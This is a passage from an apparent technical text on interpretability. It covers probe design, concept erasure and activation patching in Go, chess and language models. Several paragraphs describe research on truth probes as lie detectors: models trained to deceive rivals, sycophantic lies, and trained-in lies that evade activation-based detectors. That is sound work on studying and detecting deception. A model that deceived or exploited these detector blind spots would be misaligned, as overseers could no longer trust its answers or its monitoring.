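Two papers criticise selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. That accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task can be unnaturally easy, because giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language. Selectivity is useful for comparing probes, but it has no threshold above which a concept counts as decodable.

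### How powerful the probe should be

A powerful probe can compute the concept itself from activations that contain only the information needed to compute it. For example, a probe as large as KataGo could learn to judge groups from the raw board, and its success would reveal nothing about KataGo. A weak probe, however, can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

Hewitt and Liang found that they could often shrink a probe with little loss of accuracy on the real task. Cutting the neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on real parts of speech only from 97.3 to 97.2 percent, but on random tags from 92.8 to 80.6 percent. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a neural probe was still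 the most accurate even after they had tuned the probes for selectivity, so the simplest probe apparently could not decode some of that information.

McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical probe that is too weak. Suppose one channel of AlphaZero's network marks the square of any queen that the opponent can capture. A probe limited to a few weights will use only the squares where queens are most often in danger, so it will score below 1 even though the channel contains the complete answer.

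Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines accuracy and complexity in one measure. The measure is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has memorised thousands of words takes many bits to describe, which raises the total. Barez and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of using the least powerful probe that works and checking that the result holds across random seeds and data splits.

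### Probes on Go networks

Tomlin, He and Klein, in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 Go games that volunteers had annotated move by move for teaching. They used the 458,182 comments from the 9,524 games played on full-size boards. They probed ELF OpenGo, the strong self-play engine that also lost some games to the cyclic adversary, and a weaker network that had learned to imitate human moves.

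The labels for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls came from code that searched each board for these patterns. The labels for 30 Go terms, such as "atari" (a threat to capture on the next move), showed whether the comment on a position contained the term.

Even the most common terms appear in only a few percent of comments, so a probe that always predicted "not mentioned" would be highly accurate but useless. Tomlin and colleagues therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives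 0.

| Label | AUC, imitation network | AUC, ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns found by code (average of four) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| "pincer" | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "opponents" | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| "atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "alive" | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| "me" | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The score of 0.73 for "atari" does not show that ELF OpenGo represents threats poorly, since commentators often leave an obvious threat unmentioned and discuss shapes that never appear on the board. "Me" shows how much the labels matter. It is the Japanese term for the same concept as "eye", but in English comments it is also a common pronoun. The researchers included the ordinary word "opponents" as a control, yet it scores higher than most Go terms, presumably because its probe picks up the kinds of position in which commentators tend to use the word.

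Simple rules can find the patterns on the raw board, so the average of 0.98 for them is less impressive than it looks. The probes found them best in early layers. Ladders were the hardest of the four, but even their label marks only moves that start or continue a ladder, not whether the ladder captures anything. The terms were easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy, but the team did not compare ELF OpenGo with an untrained copy.

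None of these labels indicates whether a group can be captured. The closest is "alive", but its probe mostly predicts when a commentator will mention the subject.

### Probes that read a correlated property

Even with good labels and high selectivity, a probe can detect a property that merely accompanies the concept. A probe that detects the red sign in front of a closed bridge, rather than the closure itself, would pass a control task easily. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a chess concept from a confounder, and that fresh test positions do not help if the two also occur together in those positions. Researchers have to find inputs where one is present without the other.

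Probes for truth have had the most tests of this kind. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for true and false statements. On scientific facts outside the training data, the probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, below chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18 percent, so these probes did respond to negation, but far too little. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53 and 60 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data.

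This failure could lie in the probe or in the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by training new probes on each altered set of statements. For Llama 3.1 8B, a neural probe trained on negated statements did as well as one trained on the originals. So the information was available for negated statements, at least in this newer model, and a probe that fails on them may be using the wrong direction. With typos, unusual word order or translation into French or Spanish, accuracy dropped even for probes trained on the altered statements. For typos and word order, it dropped further the less the text resembled ordinary writing. Under all three kinds of change, the model's information about truth seems to have become weaker, or at least harder for these probes to extract.

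A retrained probe tests whether the information is available, and a frozen one tests whether the network still encodes it in the same way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between the results of the two tests. Probes reached an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and probes for one kind of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, usually worked on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so the failure to transfer did not mean that the model lacked a general direction for truth.

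A probe's training data may also leave unclear what the probe measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained the model Gemma-2-9B with rewards to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. Tested on conversations with rivals, it had an AUC of 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded, and the first probe's result does not show that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe had seen about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may have read a retained copy.

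Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to deceive rivals. The probes differed only in the wording of the system prompt in their training data. Both scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that set truth against three properties that usually accompany it: how likely the model is to produce an answer, what a character it is playing believes, and whether the answer follows instructions. In one example the model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as (13), which breaks the format, and the wrong answer as [11], which follows it. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A probe trained on both plain and negated facts, the obvious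 remedy for the failure on negation, had an AUC of 0.105 on this one. It had mostly learned to detect obedience.

The team then trained a probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.000 on all three tests, as expected, since it was designed for them. Its score of 0.976 on a separate test is a better sign. In that test, Llama 3.3 70B plays characters such as a flat-earther, and the probe has to recognise true and false answers in that setting. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 on the one with characters.

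Lies that researchers train into a model are harder to detect than lies they ask for in a prompt. *Did You Lie* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to lie about what they apparently believed. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models' lies than on prompted lies.

### A proposed probe for capturable groups

A proposed experiment on KataGo could apply these lessons. Researchers would train a linear probe for "this group can be captured", freeze it, and test it on cyclic minimal pairs, in which one stone opens or closes the ring without changing the group's status.

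The label would be true if the opponent can capture the group even when its owner moves first. It should come from exhaustive search where possible, and otherwise from strong players who check the result by playing it out, because KataGo's own evaluation is unreliable for rings. For each group, the probe would receive the average of each channel over the group's stones, so its input would have the same length for groups of any size. The researchers would train the probe on ordinary positions without large rings, and choose which layer to probe using held-out ordinary positions before looking at any ring.

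The main risk, as in Jayabahu's experiment, is that a probe could learn either whether a group can be captured or whether the network evaluates it as capturable. The two almost always agree on ordinary positions, so the training set should include many ordinary groups that the network evaluates incorrectly without search, to separate them.

The test set would need both capturable and safe groups, each with the ring closed and with the ring broken. Without the safe groups, a probe that labeled every ring capturable would appear to succeed. With 200 closed rings, 90 percent accuracy would have a margin of error of about 4 points. If the frozen probe failed on closed rings, the researchers would train a second probe on some of them and test it on others from different games.

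| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The frozen probe is right on broken and closed rings | The network encodes the status of rings correctly, in the same form as for other groups, but its outputs do not follow that information |
| The frozen probe is right only on broken rings, and the retrained probe is right on new closed rings | The correct information is present in a different form, and the frozen probe relied on a proxy that fails on rings |
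| The frozen probe is right only on broken rings, and the retrained probe also fails on closed ones | The correct information is probably absent, or too complicated for this probe to extract |
| The frozen probe is wrong on both | The probe does not carry over to large groups or crowded boards, so the test says nothing specific about rings |

The retrained probe's success would count as evidence only if the probe clearly outperformed the same probe applied to the raw board and to an untrained copy of the network. KataGo's input marks low liberty counts, so a probe could detect many rings close to capture from those marks alone. The test should therefore include rings with more than three liberties.

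## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

Even if a probe judged every closed ring correctly, KataGo's moves might not depend on the information the probe found. To test this, researchers change an activation during a run, let the remaining layers process the changed version, and compare the output with the original. They can delete the information about a concept or replace it with the information for a different value. Both methods can give misleading results, so the controls matter as much as the intervention.

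### Removing a concept

A linear probe depends on an activation h only through w·h. The simplest removal subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h' = h − (w·h / |w|²) w

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared entries of w. Afterwards w·h' = 0 for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer.

Suppose the probe's weights are w = (3, 4), so |w|² = 25, and the activation h is typically (2, 1) when the concept is true and (−2, −1) when it is false. For (2, 1), w·h = 10, so removing the w direction gives h' = (2, 1) − 0.4·(3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). For (−2, −1), it gives h' = (−0.8, 0.6). The old probe can't distinguish these two results, because w·h' = 0 for both, but a new probe with weights (4, −3) can. Removing that direction as well would erase the concept, but it would also erase everything else, because every activation would become (0, 0).

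In real networks, researchers have usually had to repeat the removal many times. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier for a property, projected out the directions it used, and trained another on what remained. They continued until no classifier beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94 percent of the time because the word was visible in the input.

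| Property removed | Probe's accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
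| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could decode where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt performance. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removal hurt performance (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not indicate how important a property is to the task.

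The result for phrase boundaries supports this conclusion better than the correlation does. With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.9 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy also overstates how well the probe for names works, because always guessing the most common label already scores 86 percent. Ranking the probes by how far they beat this baseline gives a correlation of 0.77 with damage in the same table. The damage also rises consistently with the number of directions removed, which ranges from 22 to 738, so it may partly measure the size of the intervention. Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the importance of properties for this reason. Even the result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in layers 5 to 7.

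BERT's activations contain 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves very little of any kind. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids most of this damage. It relies on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023): no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. For a concept that is true or false, let δ be the average activation for true cases minus the average for false ones, m the overall average, and Σ the matrix of covariances between the activation's entries. The formula then becomes

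h' = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

LEACE moves each activation along δ until the two averages are equal. In the example above, δ = (4, 2), and a single step along it brings both typical activations to (0, 0). LEACE uses the covariances to determine how far to move each activation so that the average change is as small as possible. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of repeated projection removed 360 and still left some of the information decodable.

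Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the BERT experiment for three of the properties. Each "random" column removes as many random directions as the method to its left:

| Property removed | Repeated projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
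| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than repeated projection did, so the drop after projection was not evidence that BERT used those properties. LEACE reduced accuracy much less, but always more than its random control. BERT therefore seems to use the properties, though far less than the original figures suggested.

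LEACE is also precise enough to apply at every layer of a network. Using it to erase part-of-speech information throughout the language model LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left the error at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between entries raised the error to 3.24. The choice of method can therefore more than double a concept's apparent importance.

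None of these methods removes information that only a nonlinear function could extract, and the network's later layers are nonlinear, so they may still use it. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had apparently rebuilt most of the property from traces that the removal missed. The network may therefore still be using a concept even if its output doesn't change after such a removal.

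### Changing a concept's value

Deleting a concept can also leave an activation that no input would produce. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the subject is singular, so the verb should be "locks". Deleting the subject's grammatical number would match no real sentence, because every subject in an English sentence has one, as Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. Changing the number from singular to plural has a natural target, since the same sentence can be written with "boys" in place of "boy". The prediction is that the model will then prefer "lock".

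Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation saved from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save an activation from this run and insert it at the same place in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the answer depends on information in the inserted activation.

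This replaces everything that differs between the two activations, including anything about iron or French cooking. Researchers can narrow the test by using minimal pairs as inputs, or by patching only along one direction v, whose length is 1:

h' = h + (v·s − v·h) v

Here s is the saved activation and h is the activation being modified. The component of h along v is replaced with the component of s along v, and the rest of h stays the same.

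Steering adds a fixed multiple of a direction v to every activation, h' = h + βv, and needs no second run. The direction might be the average difference in activations between true and false cases. The researcher has to choose β. If it is too small, steering has no effect even when the network uses v, and if it is too large, the activation is far from any that the network normally produces. Patching avoids this choice because it takes the value from the second run.

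### Controls

Almost any large change to an activation makes a network worse, so a random control has to remove as many directions as the real intervention, and ideally as much of the activation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports both checks. In Chameleon-7B, the researchers removed the direction that separates the average text activation from the average image activation. Accuracy on navigation puzzles written in words fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. In a further test, removing the real direction opened a 15.2-point gap between the two kinds of task, but random directions that removed the same amount of the activation opened no gap (−1.9 points).

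The logic puzzles are a different kind of control. An intervention on one concept should not affect unrelated abilities, and if everything gets worse together, the most likely cause is general damage to the network. Researchers should choose which unrelated abilities to test, and how strong to make the intervention, before they see the final test data.

The output should also change in the predicted direction. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, traces this requirement to earlier work on grammar, which used linguistic theory to predict which verb form should become more likely. If an intervention marks a bridge as closed, the delivery robot should turn back. If it starts driving in circles instead, its behaviour has changed, but that isn't evidence that it uses the concept.

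As a fourth check, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct label for each property after removing it, then retrained the part of the network that followed. Word accuracy recovered to 97 percent for coarse parts of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so removing the grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

### Null results in a counting network

Huang and Chang copied activations between runs of a 12-layer transformer that counts shapes in images. Probes on the activations for object patches recovered the total best in the final layers, where copying those activations had no effect. A separate classification activation gathers information from the image patches and supplies the answer. In the main experiment, one image showed a square and a rectangle and the other showed only the square. Copying the square's activation between the two runs in the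 middle layers flipped the answer. The square was identical in both images, so its activation in those layers must have carried information about the rest of the image.

These patterns held across 20 pairs of images, but with more objects the middle-layer effect was incomplete. In one test, Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into an image of the rectangle alone, and the answer rose to 2, never to 3. It also rose only to 2 when the source image had four objects. The middle activations influence the answer, but they don't behave like a stored total that is copied to the output.

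The null result in the final layers could come from redundancy rather than disuse, because the background patches also carry the count by that stage. If the output followed the majority of three copies, intervening on any one of them would never change it, even though the network used all three. Researchers could check this by intervening on all the object and background patches at once. If the answer then changed, redundancy would explain the earlier null result.

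Alternatively, the network may have finished using the information in the object patches. Huang and Chang favour this explanation but call it preliminary. It is almost certainly right for the last layer, because nothing left in an object patch can reach the classification activation after the patches exchange information for the final time. For the layers just before that, the published tests intervened on only a few objects at a time, so they cannot rule out redundant copies of the information.

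Overwriting could explain another null result in the same network. A probe on the classification activation reached about 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that activation changed the answer only in the final layers. Between those layers, the classification activation was probably still receiving information from the object patches, which would have replaced the patched count with the true one. To test this, researchers could patch the activation in a middle layer and block what it receives from the image patches afterwards. If the answer then followed the patched count, the information was usable and the network had overwritten it in the original experiment.

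Because of overwriting and redundancy, a null result applies only to the activation that researchers changed, at the layer where they changed it. It doesn't show that the network doesn't use the count. Some networks also compensate for an intervention. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that language models contain backup components, which stay inactive until another component fails and then take over part of its function.

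### What drives a model's true-or-false answers

Tiwari and colleagues used removal to find out which parts of a truth probe matter to a model's behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements falsely, and probed its activation at layer 20 just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

They then split the activation into 16,384 learned components, each with a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that varies from input to input. They ranked the components first by how closely dᵢ aligned with the probe's weights, then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in fᵢ. Only 12 components appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would produce fewer than one. To remove a component, they subtracted fᵢdᵢ from the activation.

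Removing 16 shared components flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so it had not broken down. The size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Removing the 16 shared components flipped more answers than removing the 16 most aligned with the probe, even though the shared ones made up only 5.7 percent of the activation's length and the others made up 13.9 percent.

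The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the components on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared components flipped 12.2 percent of answers, the probe-only components 8.5 percent and random ones 1.0 percent. The probe-only components therefore also affect the network's answers, though less than the shared ones do.

The direction of the flips is also weaker evidence than it looks. Shared components carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them should turn "True" into "False". In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed that way and only 4 changed the other way. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so far more of those answers could change. Twelve percent of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4 percent of the "False" ones. The predicted asymmetry remains, but it is about three to one instead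 of twenty to one. Removing the components also did not make the model honest, since its accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent.

The probe's direction predicts truth almost perfectly, but removing the entire direction flipped only 18 percent of answers, so it has some influence on the answers but does not determine most of them. Removing 16 components chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their strength flipped nearly as many, 17.6 percent. A probe can therefore help locate what the model uses if researchers also consider how active each component is and then test the result by intervening.

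### How interventions mislead

Canby and colleagues measured how often an intervention works as intended. They tried to change or delete BERT's representation of the subject's number in sentences like the one about the boy and the keys, then checked the altered activation with separate probes trained on other sentences. One score, completeness, measures how fully these probes register the intended change. The other score measures how well the intervention spares a different property, the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

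In the last layer, repeated projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for sparing the other noun. Another method used the same classifiers to push the activation across their boundaries, to change the number instead of deleting it. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for sparing the other noun. Methods that followed the gradient of a small neural probe changed the number fairly completely (0.73 to 0.89) but affected the other noun much more, scoring only 0.37 to 0.40 for sparing it. In earlier layers, these nonlinear methods balanced the two scores best, and no method did well in every layer.

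Incomplete removal can make a concept that the network uses look unimportant, and collateral damage can make an unused concept look important. Canby and colleagues suggest that the low completeness of deletion may partly reflect the measurement, because the checking probes were trained on real sentences. Every subject in those sentences is singular or plural, so the probes may be unreliable on an activation that encodes neither.

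Patching can also create an effect that the network does not normally have. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is

0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The signal travels through h3. Nothing reads h1, and h2 could change the output but is always zero.

Suppose we patch the activation from a run on 3 into a run on 1, but only along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 along v, so the patch adds √2·v = (1, 1, 0). The new activation is (2, 1, 1), which no input to this network produces. The output is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, the same as if we had replaced the whole activation. The patch gets this output by using the difference in h1, which has no effect on the output, to switch on h2, a dormant pathway. The result therefore misleadingly suggests that v carries the input.

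Something similar happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a text in which Mary and John go to a shop, followed by "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly predicts "Mary", partly by using the order of the first two names. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one component of layer 8 so that patching it would make the model behave as if the names had come in the opposite order. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 percent, but patching the whole component increased that preference by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect any later computation, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. In the same test, the effect of a direction trained on the main activation passed between layers fell only from 141 to 128 percent, and they regard this direction as genuine.

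In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that everyone would accept. The tiny network partly supports this. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its activation can be described with different axes, where v carries the signal, one of the other two directions is unread and the other is dormant. They answer that in a real language model such a change of axes would have to mix separate components. Wu and colleagues' reply weakens the case for the word "illusion" more than it weakens the practical warning, because whichever axes one uses, patching along one direction had a large effect where replacing the whole component had almost none.

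Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching all of it. If researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. The sum is exact in the tiny network, where patching along v changes the output by 2, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −2, and patching h3 changes it by 2, for a total of 2. A part therefore has more effect than the whole only when the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's layer 8, the rest of the component would have to move the output about 55 points in that direction.

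Training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to find parts of this kind. In a small language model judging film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that such a direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire final activation. Across many models and tasks, training the direction to match the whole activation's effect instead removed most of the excess. They recommend always reporting a learned direction's effect alongside the effect of replacing the whole activation, which requires no training. If the learned direction's effect is far larger, that is a reason for suspicion.

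### Ordinary and rare inputs

Even a well-controlled intervention provides evidence only about the inputs researchers tested. Intervening on the robot that reads signs would give the same results as intervening on one that recognised closures if researchers tested only ordinary bridges, where signs and closures almost always agree.

An average can also hide large differences between ordinary cases. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT with the word to be predicted masked, accuracy fell by 66 points for determiners such as "the" but by only 9 points for nouns. Tiwari and colleagues found flipped answers in ten of their twelve categories of statement and none in the other two. A model may depend on a concept for some inputs and on something else for the rest.

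Researchers need inputs in which the concept and its likely proxy disagree. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", for example, the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. If the model uses the subject to choose the verb, changing only the information about the subject should change the verb, and changing only the information about the keys should not. Adding more simple sentences would not help, because the subject and the nearest noun agree in most of them. A model that took its verb from the nearest noun would do well on those sentences, and interventions on them would seem to confirm that it uses the subject.

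In KataGo, patching an activation from a position with a safe group into one with a doomed group would probably change the evaluation correctly, as long as neither group was a ring. The network could produce that result either by actually judging whether the group can be captured or by using a count that fails on rings.

### A proposed patch for KataGo

Channels M4 and K15 in KataGo's layer 26 are a natural place to intervene because they differ most between closed and broken rings. The researchers would collect several dozen new minimal pairs in which one stone opens or closes a doomed ring and the same player is to move. They would keep the pairs where the network, without search, wrongly rates the closed ring as safe but judges the broken one correctly. They would then copy the values of M4 and K15 at every point of the board from the broken-ring run into the closed-ring run.

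To measure the effect, let z be the log odds that the ring's owner wins, according to the value output:

recovery = (z_patched − z_closed) / (z_broken − z_closed)

If z is 4 for the closed ring (a 98 percent chance of winning), −4 for the broken one (2 percent) and −2 after the patch (12 percent), recovery is 75 percent. The patch should lower the owner's estimated chances, and the reverse patch, from the closed ring into the broken one, should raise them.

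Copying the complete state that layer 26 passes on should give exactly 100 percent recovery, because everything after it depends on that state. This checks the code and provides the reference that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. A second control would copy two random channels, scaled so that the change is equally large. A third would use pairs in which the stone makes no difference because the ring is already broken, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared activations.

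The main doubt about M4 and K15 is that they may carry only a general estimate of who is winning, and these controls do not address it. If that is all they carry, the patch would correct the evaluation without supplying any information about rings. The researchers should also copy the two channels from positions that contain no ring but have the same value of z as the broken one. They should also check the policy output in positions where one move still saves the ring. A general estimate that the owner is losing would not indicate where to play, so if the patch raised the probability of the saving move, that would suggest the channels carry more specific information.

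| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Recovery is high with the broken ring but low with ring-free positions, and the saving move becomes more likely | The outputs use these channels as a judgement of the ring, and that judgement is wrong when the ring is closed |
| Recovery is equally high with ring-free positions | The channels carry a general estimate of who is winning, and the mistake about the ring probably arises in earlier layers |
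| Recovery is near zero for the two channels but 100 percent for the complete state | The error reaches the outputs through other channels or through redundant copies, and M4 and K15 may be by-products |
| Random channels have a similar effect, or the evaluation moves the wrong way | The patch has disturbed the network in general and says nothing about rings |

Patching is less likely to activate a dormant pathway here than with a trained direction, because Wang and colleagues chose M4 and K15 for how they differ in normal runs, not for their effect when patched. But the patch still combines two channels from one position with 254 from another, a mixture the network would never produce by itself. The researchers could repeat the patch with larger and larger sets of channels, and at earlier layers, to see whether recovery rises steadily or depends on one unusual mixture.

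High recovery would show that the later layers respond correctly when they receive the right value, but not that the network ever computes that value for a closed ring, because the patch copies it from a position where the ring is open. Only a probe on the unpatched run could show whether the network computes it. If such a probe classified closed rings correctly at layer 26 while the outputs still followed M4 and K15, KataGo would have the information but not use it. If no probe could do so at any layer, the patch would have supplied information that the network probably lacks.

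## Interventions in agents that plan and act

The KataGo patch is only a proposal, but researchers have run similar experiments on other networks that choose moves, routes or robot movements. The most convincing edits make the agent carry out a different action that the researchers specified in advance, rather than just spoiling the correct one.

### Legal moves in Othello-GPT

In an early example, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games, without showing it the board. Each move in Othello must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Probes could read from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. When the team changed a disc's colour in the activations, the model's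 predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the changed board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move in a transcript, not to win, so these edits test how well it follows the rules rather than how well it chooses moves. Researchers later examined whether it tracks the board with the general rule for flipping discs or with many local rules, each covering a few squares. The edits do not show which it uses, because a large collection of local rules could respond correctly to most edits and fail only on patterns that none of them covered.

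### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. They used only its policy network, which reaches a Lichess rating above 2600 even without search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate activation for each of the 64 squares.

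The concept was the move that the player should make after the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activation for h4 should matter before White has moved. The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. A simple probe, given the destination of the first move, predicted the later move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network.

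The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, which would probably miss a detail that matters only two moves later. They then ran Leela on the original position, patching in one square's activation at a time from the changed position. At layer 10, patching the later move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares lowered the log odds by 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 37 percent.

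An even smaller edit had a similar effect. One attention head in layer 12 (a unit that moves information between squares) often moves it from the later move's destination square to the first move's. Setting to zero the single attention weight between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

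These effects are narrowly located, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But all the edits made the correct move less likely. None tested whether giving Leela a different later move as a target would make it choose the first move that prepares for it. The puzzles are also unusual because in 83 percent of them the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, often by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies strongly with the position.

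### Moves that Leela finds and then discards

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so their results could not show whether look-ahead ever works without producing the right move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They fed each layer's activations through the policy output without the later layers' contributions, which shows the move Leela would have chosen at that depth. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output did not. Using the earlier study's selection rules, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves. They also required that Leela find the rest of the winning sequence once the first move was played.

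Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the later move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. Removing the same attention weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. In one position with a forced checkmate in two, the removal cut the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. So the information was present and made the correct move more likely, but other influences on the output outweighed it.

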